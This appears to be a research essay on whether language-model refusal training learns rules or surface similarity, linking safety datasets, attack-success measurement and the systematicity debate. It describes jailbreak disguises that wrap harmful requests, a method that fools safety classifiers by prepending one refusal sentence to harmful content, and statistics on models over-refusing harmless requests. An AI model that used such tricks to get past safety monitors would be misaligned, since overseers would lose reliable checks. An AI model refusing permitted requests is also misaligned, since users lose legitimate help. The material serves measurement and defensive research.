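# Does Learned Refusal in Language Models Follow Rules or Surface Similarity?

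## What is refusal training, and how is refusal measured?

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers mostly do this by collecting thousands of requests that the model should refuse, writing or generating a refusal for each, and training the model to produce those refusals. Once the model is in use, people send it requests that were not in the collection.

Suppose the collection contains many requests for help with burgling houses, and a user asks for help emptying a stranger's storage unit. The model may have learned something like a rule (don't help people steal) that covers both cases. Or it may have learned what refused requests tend to look like, in which case its response depends on how closely the new request resembles them. We cannot tell which it learned from the training examples, because either kind of model would refuse all of them.

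### How refusals get into a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has no consistent habit of answering questions or declining to answer them. Post-training gives it those habits, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply requests with example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. In preference training, they supply two answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

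Training can introduce refusals at any stage. In SFT, the refusal is the example answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) built its preference data by sampling three answers to each harmful prompt. Where the model had both refused and complied, the refusal became the preferred answer and the unsafe one the rejected answer. For reinforcement learning, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used a grader that rates answers from 1 to 5. The reward is (help − 1)/4 on a harmless request and (5 − harm)/4 on a harmful one, with a quarter of the weight on the model's visible reasoning if there is any. A flat refusal therefore earns 1 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. Someone has to label every request beforehand so that the right formula applies, but the model sees only the request, not the label.

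SFT seems to account for most of the reduction in harmful help. Latif and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at each released stage on a standard set of harmful requests. The base model gave substantive harmful help in 39.0% of cases. The other 61% were not necessarily refusals, since a base model may just ramble. After SFT, the chat version gave substantive harmful help in 3.0% of cases. DPO raised the rate, and the final model's rate was 3.9%.

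### What the examples look like

The Allen Institute publishes its training recipes, so anyone can look at the examples. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 939,344 SFT prompts, including 110,983 (about 12%) for safety and non-compliance. Removing them lowered the 8B model's average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills roughly unchanged. *Olmo 3* (2025) reuses the safety prompts in a much larger mix. For the 7B reasoning model, they make up about 4% of the SFT prompts (89,642 of 2,268,468) and about 6% of the preference prompts. Its reinforcement-learning data has no safety category.

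Many of these "safety" prompts are harmless, and deliberately so. One of the main sources in both recipes is WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. It has four types of example:

| Type | Number | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, such as one for a list of undercover agents | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Plain harmless request that shares keywords with harmful ones or touches a sensitive subject, such as how to eliminate bacteria from raw sushi | 50,050 | Answer |
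| Harmful request inside a disguise, such as an invented research project | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Harmless request inside the same sort of disguise | 78,706 | Answer |

The disguised harmful requests reuse the refusals written for their plain counterparts, so the model trains on the same refusal for two very different wordings. According to *WildGuard* (2024), the other large source, WildGuardMix, has a similar make-up but also includes some real user conversations.

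### The objective, and what it leaves open

Stripped down, training on such data minimizes a sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim H}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim B}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests $x$ with their refusals $r$, $B$ is the set of harmless requests with their answers $a$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$. Each term shrinks as the model gives more probability to the example responses in that term. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss penalizes failing to answer harmless requests relative to failing to refuse harmful ones. Recipes like Tülu 3 have no explicit $\lambda$, so the proportions of the data mix set this balance. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a variant in which the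 harmless term keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

The weight matters most for requests that the model cannot tell apart. Take a group of look-alike requests that contains a share $h$ of the harmful examples and a share $b$ of the harmless ones, and treat every response as either a refusal or an answer. The group adds $-h \log p - \lambda b \log(1-p)$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability of refusing, and this is lowest at

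$$p = \frac{h}{h + \lambda b}$$

If $h$ and $b$ are equal, the model's optimal refusal rate is 50% at $\lambda = 1$ and 20% at $\lambda = 4$. If $b$ is zero, the optimal rate is 100% for any $\lambda$.

*WildTeaming at Scale* comes close to testing the zero case. It trained Llama 2 7B on general data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. With all four types of WildJailbreak data, the model refused 1.6% of new disguised harmless requests. With only the harmful types, it refused 54.4%. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%, presumably because the general data still contained many ordinary questions with helpful answers. So the disguise itself had triggered refusals, and adding harmless requests in the same disguise to the training data nearly eliminated them. Including the harmless examples raised compliance with disguised harmful requests only from 0.2% to 1.7%.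 But the test requests came from the same generator as the training requests, so these low figures may not hold for disguises produced in other ways.

The objective does not specify *why* a request is harmful. A model could therefore separate $H$ from $B$ by harm itself or by any surface cue, meaning a word, phrase or format that accompanies harmful requests in the training data without making them harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to such cues. Length can also become a cue. *How I Aligned Your Model* warns that without added ordinary examples, its safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals.

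### Two errors

A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The usual measure of the first error is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate measures the second, as the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Reporting only one of them can mislead, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, and a model with no refusal training would have a very low over-refusal rate. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two safety-trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a perfect safety score on harmful requests stated outright. On XSTest, a set that includes harmless requests with alarming words, their over-refusal rates were 41.2% and 36.4%, against 1.6% for the model they started from.

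### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Both rates require a person, or more often a program, to label the answers. The cheapest method is keyword matching, which looks for phrases such as "I can't help". In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), it agreed with the majority of human labellers on only 80% of answers and found more refusals than they did. Keyword matching can also count a harmless answer as a successful attack because the answer contains no refusal phrase. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, noting that it is false.

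Judge models do better on average. These are language models, or smaller classifiers built from them, that read the request and the answer and give a verdict. Their verdicts depend heavily on their instructions. The judge prompt in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) sensibly excludes from "refusal" any answer that declines and then supplies the content anyway. It generally excludes garbled text too, so an answer labeled "not a refusal" is not necessarily harmful. Judges also err in different directions, so readers cannot apply the same correction to all of them. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge disagreed with people on 5 of 97 answers, each time calling a safe answer harmful. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) mostly made the opposite error, missing harm that experts saw in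 26 of 270 answers.

Wan and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the scoring method can change a result. They ran eight methods on identical answers. For 520 answers from Llama 3 8B, the HarmBench classifier gave an ASR of 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7%, and a human labeller gave 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier had missed fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation tool had flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Llama 3 looked safer than Llama 2 according to the HarmBench classifier, less safe according to the moderation tool, and almost equally safe according to the human labels. Large effects are much more reliable than gaps of two or three points between models. Under all eight methods, a second, far stronger attack beat the first by 58 points or more.

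Classifiers used to judge refusal can mistake a harmful answer for a safe one because it opens with a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited the training data for safety classifiers, including WildGuardMix. Of its 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, 10,651 were refusals, and all of these were labeled "unharmful". A classifier trained on this data therefore gets no examples of answers that refuse and then provide the harmful content. To create such examples, the researchers inserted one sentence of refusal at the start of harmful answers and changed nothing else. For the classifier trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.7% of cases. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so in 0.7%.

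"I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.4% of verdicts, while "I cannot" alone flipped 4.6% and "fulfill your request" flipped none. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize an expressed refusal, not just a keyword, and to rely on it instead of judging the rest of the answer. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe answers changed their verdicts in about 5% of cases, close to their control rates. The classifiers differ in other ways too, so this comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the training data caused the difference. This error could make an ASR too low, because models do sometimes refuse and then comply. *WildTeaming at Scale* found such answers in an older training set.

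Human judgment is still the reference standard, but people disagree too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 1,200 answers as refusals or not, and their agreement was 0.65 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is harder still. The labeller in Wan and colleagues' study could judge whether code would run, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

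### One try or many

Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. ASR@k counts a request as a success if any of *k* tries gets a harmful answer. With a 10% chance on each independent try,

$$\text{ASR@}10 = 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The same model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% or 65% depending on how many times the tester asks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write that comparing such figures is a mistake like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

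You can't calculate ASR@10, the share of requests that succeed at least once in ten tries, from the average single-try success rate, or the reverse. If every request has a 10% chance of success on each try, ASR@10 is about 65%. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the single-try rate is still 10%, but ASR@10 is also 10%. Real models fall between these two cases, and where they fall depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, the average single-try rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the chances of individual requests spread out considerably.

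Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers as harmful, independently each time, it will report at least one success within ten tries for nearly 10% of requests, even if every answer is safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that a single positive verdict is weak evidence of a real success when an attack relies on heavy sampling.

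Refusal measurements also depend on which model is tested, because the same refusal examples can leave models open to noticeably different requests. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to 150 small models and measured how often each failed to refuse some 3,200 disguised harmful requests. Two copies of one base model that differed only in the order of their post-training examples had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

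## What is systematicity, and do neural networks show it?

Cognitive scientists have long asked whether a learner has picked up a rule or just a lot of examples. In the standard example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it. Cognitive scientists call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand others made of the same parts. Similarly, if a model followed a rule when it refused to help with theft from a house, it would also refuse to help with theft from a storage unit, provided it could tell what a storage unit was.

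### The 1988 argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made systematicity famous in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they used it to argue against connectionism. Connectionism models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, and today's language models descend from such networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older "classical" view that thinking operates on symbols, much as a computer program does.

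They start by observing that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book could know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat", because you can learn any entry in a phrase book without learning the rest. Vocabulary is like a phrase book in this way, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help anyone with "deciduous conifer". So the claim concerns only new arrangements of words that the speaker already knows.

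Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended this observation from language to thought. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They expected the same of animals, since it would be very strange to find one that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

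One possible explanation is that the mind uses symbols. Suppose it represents the thought that John loves Mary as a structure with separate parts, loves(John, Mary), and has operations that work on that structure. A mind that can build loves(John, Mary) then has everything it needs to build loves(Mary, John). The parts, or constituents, must also mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call the principle of compositionality. Idioms break this principle, so knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

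The explanation also covers inference. "John and Mary went to the store" implies that John went to the store. A process that infers one part of a conjunction from the whole works the same way however many parts there are. So we shouldn't expect anyone to be able to draw this conclusion from a list of two or four names but not from a list of three.

A network does not guarantee any of this. Suppose one unit stands for John as the lover and another for John as the loved. The labels show us that the units are related, but a network can have one without the other. A designer could wire a network to handle both sentences or only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that the architecture is "utterly indifferent" among such possibilities.

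They accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbol system, and thought that connectionists should be content with explaining the implementation. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, to illustrate the difference between producing systematic behavior and explaining it. A list of all four sentences covers the language, and is probably the most efficient way to store it. But a list could just as easily contain only three of them, so if every speaker turns out to have all four, the list doesn't explain why.

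### Replies to the argument

*Systematicity redux* describes the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. Their theory of the mind is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, but if they explain it by building a symbol system out of network parts, they have not offered an alternative to symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two common responses from critics: that specialized networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and that people can be less systematic than they claimed.

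Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, supplied the best-known way for a network to represent structure, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. Each word gets a vector (a list of numbers), and so does each role that a word can play, such as lover or loved. To bind a word to a role, multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a table of products called a tensor product. The representation of the whole sentence is the sum of these tables:

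$$S = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a word (the "filler") and $r_i$ the vector for its role.

A toy example shows how this works. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1), and leave out the verb. Then

$$\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Mary loves John} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

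The left column is John plus Mary in both tables, so it records which names occur. The right column is the lover minus the loved, so it records who loves whom. Multiplying each row by (1, 1), adding the products, and halving the sum gives the lover. For "John loves Mary", the result is (1, 2), which is John. A network that could read only the left column would treat the two sentences as identical. The counterpart in refusal would be a model that reacts to the words in a request and ignores how they combine.

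Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and it gets gradually worse as a structure uses more roles than the network can keep apart. The same units can represent either sentence, so a network using this scheme does not need separate wiring for each.

Fodor rejected Smolensky's solution, writing in the subtitle of *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that it "still doesn't work". One objection from Fodor's side of the debate is that a symbolic formula literally contains a symbol for John, which can have effects, while the tables above contain only sums from which a mathematician can extract John. This seems less worrying if the network itself does the extracting, since later units would then respond to John. A problem that is harder to dismiss is that nothing forces a network to use tensor products. As Goodale and Mascarenhas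 point out, Smolensky accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network what symbols provide almost automatically.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued, however, that symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity. In *Explaining Systematicity*, Aizawa (1997) compared the argument from systematicity with explanations from the history of science and found that it sets a very high standard. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his main example, a machine whose symbols are John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but blocks the reverse of each. The machine is compositional, because its sentences have parts that keep their meanings, but it is not systematic. To rule out such a machine, a classicist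 has to assume that the mind's program has no such blocks, and the theory of symbols alone does not imply that.

Aizawa draws a comparison with astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could account for this only by adding an assumption that tied the two planets to the Sun. In Copernicus's system, it follows from the positions of the orbits. By that standard, network and symbolic theories both fall short, as Ptolemy's system does, because each needs an added assumption to produce systematicity. Phillips (2007), in a review of Aizawa's book *The Systematicity Arguments*, agrees that both fall short by this standard, but suspects that a standard taken from astronomy may not suit cognitive science.

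Goodale and Mascarenhas defend symbols by pointing out that the blocking program is strictly more complicated. A grammar needs one clause to let any name fill any slot, but it has to sort the names into groups if only some can go first. This is a reasonable defence of symbols as a default, but it needs the extra assumption that minds prefer the simpler grammar.

For a trained network, the corresponding question is which solutions training tends to find. Eponon and colleagues regard alignment training as one more Ptolemaic addition, because the architecture does not require the behaviour that the training produces. That may be right as philosophy of science, but if some kind of training reliably produced systematic refusal, developers would have little reason to care that the architecture did not require it. Experiments are needed to find out whether any kind of training does this.

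### Right answers and the parts behind them

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. A system has behavioural systematicity if it gives the right outputs for new combinations of familiar parts. It has representational systematicity if its internal states have parts that combine, as the expression loves(John, Mary) does. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, while most benchmarks test behaviour.

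The four-sentence language shows that correct behaviour does not prove that a learner's internal representations have parts. In a larger language, a thousand names and a hundred verbs make 100 million sentences of the form "John loves Mary" (1,000 × 100 × 1,000). A learner that handles a random sample of them correctly after training on a few thousand cannot be looking them up in a list, but it could still be relying on a shortcut that happens to work on the test sentences.

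Psychologists ran into this with a task that seemed to show that animals grasp "same" and "different". The animal sees a pair of items, which may be the same or different, and must then choose another pair that has the same relation. As Vegner and colleagues recount, later experiments found that some animals were responding to how much variety there was among the items, without reasoning about the relation.

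A model can also represent the parts of a task internally and still fail to generalize. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) learned a task built from recombinable hidden variables. Researchers could read those variables off its internal activations, but the model failed on new combinations because it did not use them. Likewise, finding that a model internally represents a request as harmful would not establish whether that information affects its refusals.

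How new the test combinations are also matters. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner that has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" shows only weak systematicity if it can handle "Mary loves John", because it has already seen Mary as a subject and John as an object. Strong systematicity requires handling words in positions they never occupied in training, including inside embedded clauses. An intermediate level includes embedded clauses but no words in new positions. Human systematicity is closest to the strong kind, and Vegner and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks test something weaker.

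### What small networks learned

The classic experiments trained small networks from scratch, mostly on invented languages. They are outdated as a guide to what AI can do now, but they are still useful because the experimenters controlled exactly which combinations appeared in the training data. This is rarely possible with a large language model.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known benchmark, SCAN, in 2018. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network must translate each into a sequence of actions. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walking steps. Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways. One division was random. Another kept the longest action sequences for the test. In the third, the network saw one word only on its own during training, though it saw other words in longer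 commands, and was then tested on longer commands containing that word.

Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* found that the networks could generalize to commands that resembled their training data, but accuracy fell dramatically when a familiar word appeared in an unfamiliar combination. Dividing the commands randomly between training and testing is a very easy test, because it leaves the network little to recombine. Lake and Baroni sometimes used only about 2% of the commands for training. Even then, according to Vegner and colleagues, each test command without an "and" or "after" had already appeared in training about eight times on average, presumably inside longer commands.

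Good scores on the harder divisions need careful interpretation too. Jasmijn Bastings, Baroni and colleagues argued, also in 2018, that models could do well on SCAN through simple modelling tricks, without any structured representations.

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, uses sentences closer to ordinary English. The network reads a sentence and writes a logical formula for its meaning. Some test sentences put a familiar noun in a new role, for instance as an object when training had shown it only as a subject. Others have a new structure. For example, the network trains on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" describes the object, and is tested on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" describes the subject.

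The original models had trouble with new structures, partly because of the answer format. A revised version of the benchmark, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed how their variables were numbered, without changing what any formula meant. The same models then did much better. So details of notation that are unrelated to combining parts can lower a model's score.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported an apparent breakthrough. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a network practice at learning new miniature languages. Each training item has a few examples from one language, followed by a question. The examples might show that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue disc, and "dax blicket" three red discs. The network must work out that "fep blicket" means three blue discs. The meanings change from item to item, so memorizing that "dax" is red doesn't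 help. Lake and Baroni compared the network with people, who did the task without this practice, and wrote that it could "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge".

Two re-examinations found much less systematicity than that suggests. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) checked how new the test languages were, ignoring differences in labelling such as which nonsense word stood for "three times". In 179 of the 200 validation items, the combination of rules had already occurred among the 100,000 training items, so the network could have memorized patterns of rules and learned only to fill in the labels. The researchers also ran each test question ten times. In the three worst items, the network succeeded on just 41%, 52% and 54% of questions, and in the worst it kept treating a word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

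Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original study examples and changed only the question, drawing 100 new ones at random from the same small language. They tested the network on each question under every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25.

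Lake and Baroni's network succeeded on questions of the form "blue surround blue after blue thrice", where blue stands for a colour whose word appears only on its own in the study examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it often failed when they changed the first colour to one it had already seen in combinations, as in "red surround blue after blue thrice". This change should make the question no harder, but accuracy was about 46%. Accuracy rose to 70% when they also accepted a second, arguably valid reading. Shuffling the study examples, which should make no difference, raised accuracy under the original scoring to about 64%.

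The network's accuracy also depended on which colour was held out. With the examples in their usual order, it was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A network following a rule about surrounding one disc with others would do equally well with both colours.

The network also failed on rules whose outputs were shorter or longer than those in its training data, which were two to eight discs long. It could learn to repeat a disc up to eight times, with declining accuracy, but not nine times. It also could not learn to output a disc just once, which only requires leaving it unchanged. It failed even to copy the answers for such rules when they appeared among the study examples. When the researchers retrained the network without any rules of output length four, it could not reliably learn those rules, even though its training still included lengths three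 and five.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give the new questions to people, who may make some of these mistakes too. But someone who can repeat something three times and five times seems very unlikely to fail at four. Lake and Baroni's method clearly taught the network to recombine some things, but what it learned stayed close to the range of rules it had practised on.

### Variety in the training data

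So what would make a network go further beyond its training combinations? Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, looked for the answer in the data. They used a modified SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joins two clauses with "and" or "after". In the "and" commands, one verb, say "jump", never occurred in the first clause during training. It did occur in the second. The test then put "jump" in the first clause every time. (For "after", they swapped the two clauses.)

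They varied how evenly the eight verbs were spread over the second clause in training, and measured the spread by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of second clauses that contain verb $v$. If every second clause contains "jump", the entropy is 0. If all eight verbs are equally common there, it is 3 bits, the maximum.

The spread should matter because, when "jump" is the only verb that ever follows "and", the network could learn "and jump" as a single unit and make no errors on those commands. If "and" were also the only joining word, there would be no way to tell from the training data what each of the two words contributes. The "after" commands, which put "jump" in the first clause, make it possible to tell, but only if the network applies what it learns from one kind of command to the other. Every other verb that follows "and" gives more direct evidence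 of what each word contributes.

Accuracy rose with entropy for all three standard kinds of network that Wold and colleagues tried, from poor at 1 bit to close to perfect at the highest entropy. A network with the interchangeability of verbs built into its design solved the task at every level, so the task was solvable even at zero entropy, where the standard networks failed.

The transformer did about as well with 3,000 different training commands as with 6,000, as long as the entropy was the same. Larger models did no better, but even the largest had under five million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

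At the same entropy, the transformer did better when every verb appeared at least occasionally in the second clause than when only a few appeared equally often. Wold and colleagues tested two mixes of verbs with an entropy of 2 bits. The first included all eight verbs, but "jump" dominated. By the entropy formula, "jump" would fill about 63% of second clauses and each of the others about 5%. The second mix included only four verbs, each in a quarter of the clauses. The transformer got close to 100% right with the first mix and only about 80% with the second.

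Evenly distributed training data does not always help a network generalize. Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the meta-learning network on equal numbers of rules of each length from two to eight, where the original data had favoured short ones, and it then struggled to generalize at all. They don't explain why. However, their experiment evened out the lengths of the rules, whereas Wold and colleagues evened out the words that a fixed rule operates on. The narrower finding that a network learns to separate two parts when its training data includes each without the other seems most likely to hold elsewhere.

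### Large pretrained models

Large language models train on trillions of tokens of text, which contain far more combinations than any SCAN-like dataset. Griffiths and colleagues, including SCAN co-creator Lake, argue that such models now show much of the compositionality that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked. Their examples include a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, a combination that is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. Even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence.

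Some of the negative evidence is out of date. GPT-4 got 58% on the invented-language task in Lake and Baroni's 2023 study. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite this score as a sign that broad pretraining is not enough, but GPT-4 is now several generations old. Eponon and colleagues cite large models' difficulty with ARC, a family of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. On one version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, an ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

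These scores make it hard to argue that large networks cannot apply familiar operations in new arrangements, but they are less informative about how systematic the models are. Vegner and colleagues note that ARC has no systematic description of how its puzzles were constructed, so nobody can say exactly which combinations are new. Almost any test of a large model has the same problem, because strong systematicity means handling a word in a position where it never appeared in training, and outsiders usually cannot check the training data. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

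Griffiths and colleagues also acknowledge that a gap remains between networks and people. In one of their examples, changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They call this behaviour "more piecemeal than systematic". It is a little surprising in models that can write a proof in verse, and it suggests that a model can be systematic in what it understands but much less so in what it refuses.

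A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches the model to understand language from an enormous variety of text, while refusal training has to connect that understanding to a particular response using a far smaller and more uniform set of examples. A model could understand what a new request is asking for, but decide whether to refuse based on something else that the refused examples had in common. The small transformer whose activations contained the right variables, but whose answers did not use them, had a similar problem.

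### Combinations in refusal data

In a request, the constituents include the action, the target and the purpose. Suppose that every training example about opening a lock without a key involves somebody else's property, and that the model learns to refuse them all. It could attach the refusal to the action, the target or both together. Requests about opening one's own shed without a key, or about painting the neighbour's shed, would help to separate the two. The extra verbs in Wold and colleagues' second clause did the same. Thousands more requests about breaking into other people's sheds would not separate them, however varied the wording.

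The WildJailbreak experiment is consistent with this, since adding disguised harmless requests to the training data largely stopped the disguise itself from triggering refusals. Grammatical form may also trigger refusals if most of the refused examples share the same form.

Wold and colleagues warn that their entropy result may not extend to other forms of systematic generalization, so it may not apply directly to refusal. A large pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge that their networks lacked, and it might need only a few contrasting examples, or none, to separate an action from its target. Still, the result is a reason to check which constituents appear together in a refusal dataset rather than relying on its size alone.

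Refusal is also easier to get right for the wrong reasons than SCAN or the disc task. There are 46,656 possible sequences of six discs in six colours, so a network that produces the correct one has almost certainly used most of the information in the question. A model that correctly refuses has picked one of two options, and it can score well by relying on any cue that usually accompanies harm, provided the cue also does so in the test. Accuracy on refusal is therefore weaker evidence that a model combines the parts of a request than the same accuracy on SCAN would be, unless the test includes requests where the usual cues appear without harm or harm appears without the cues.

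The choice of test requests is therefore especially important. WildJailbreak's test requests came from the same generator as its training requests, so the test is more like SCAN's random division than SCAN's harder ones. The meta-learning network looked nearly perfect on questions much like those it had practised, but got a quarter of a fresh set wrong every time. A model with a very low attack success rate on familiar kinds of request could have a similar gap, and testing it on more requests of those kinds would not reveal the gap.

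## What would a rule predict that surface similarity would not?

A model that follows a rule and a model that relies on surface similarity will treat most requests the same way, because most new harmful requests resemble old ones. To tell the two apart, we need requests that one would refuse and the other would answer. The choice of requests depends on exactly how we define a rule and surface similarity.

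### Three accounts and a mixture

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish rules from similarity by how a learner matches a new item to what it has stored. Someone applying the rule "if it barks and is furry, it's a dog" checks only those two properties, and the animal either meets the condition or doesn't. Judging by similarity instead involves comparing the whole animal with remembered animals, and the match can be better or worse.

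For refusal, a simple version of the similarity view is that every training example votes on a new request $x$, and closer examples get more weight:

$$P(\text{refuse } x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} s(x, x_i)}{\sum_{i \in H} s(x, x_i) + \sum_{j \in B} s(x, x_j)}$$

Here $H$ is the set of requests the model learned to refuse, $B$ is the set it learned to answer, and $s$ measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two accounts differ in what $s$ compares: wording or form for word-level similarity, and content, regardless of wording, for similarity of meaning. On the third account, refusal follows a rule over the request's constituents, such as its action, target and purpose. The model identifies these and refuses if their combination meets some condition, such as helping someone steal.

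A model whose refusals don't depend on wording may be relying on similarity of meaning rather than following a rule. Hahn and Chater point out that a similarity-based process can compare things as abstract as the logical forms of sentences. A model that worked this way would refuse any paraphrase of a request to help empty a stranger's storage unit, because the request is close in meaning to the burglaries in its training data.

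A model that refuses based on similarity of meaning would differ from a rule follower on requests where one detail decides whether to refuse. Suppose a user has lost the key to their own storage unit and wants to get in. The request closely resembles one for help with a burglary, except that the user owns the contents. Under a rule against helping people steal, ownership is decisive. For the similarity-based model, ownership is one difference among many, so it should make refusal only a little less likely. Details irrelevant to the rule should also affect that model's refusals, but not a rule follower's.

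One could object that a similarity measure might give ownership all the weight. In the extreme case, we could treat two requests as identical whenever a rule gives them the same verdict and as completely different otherwise, which would reproduce the rule exactly. Hahn and Chater reject this as a measure of similarity because it has no degrees and ignores everything else the requests share. But less extreme weightings are harder to rule out. Researchers therefore have to choose their measure before they look at the refusals, or they could use similarity to explain any result.

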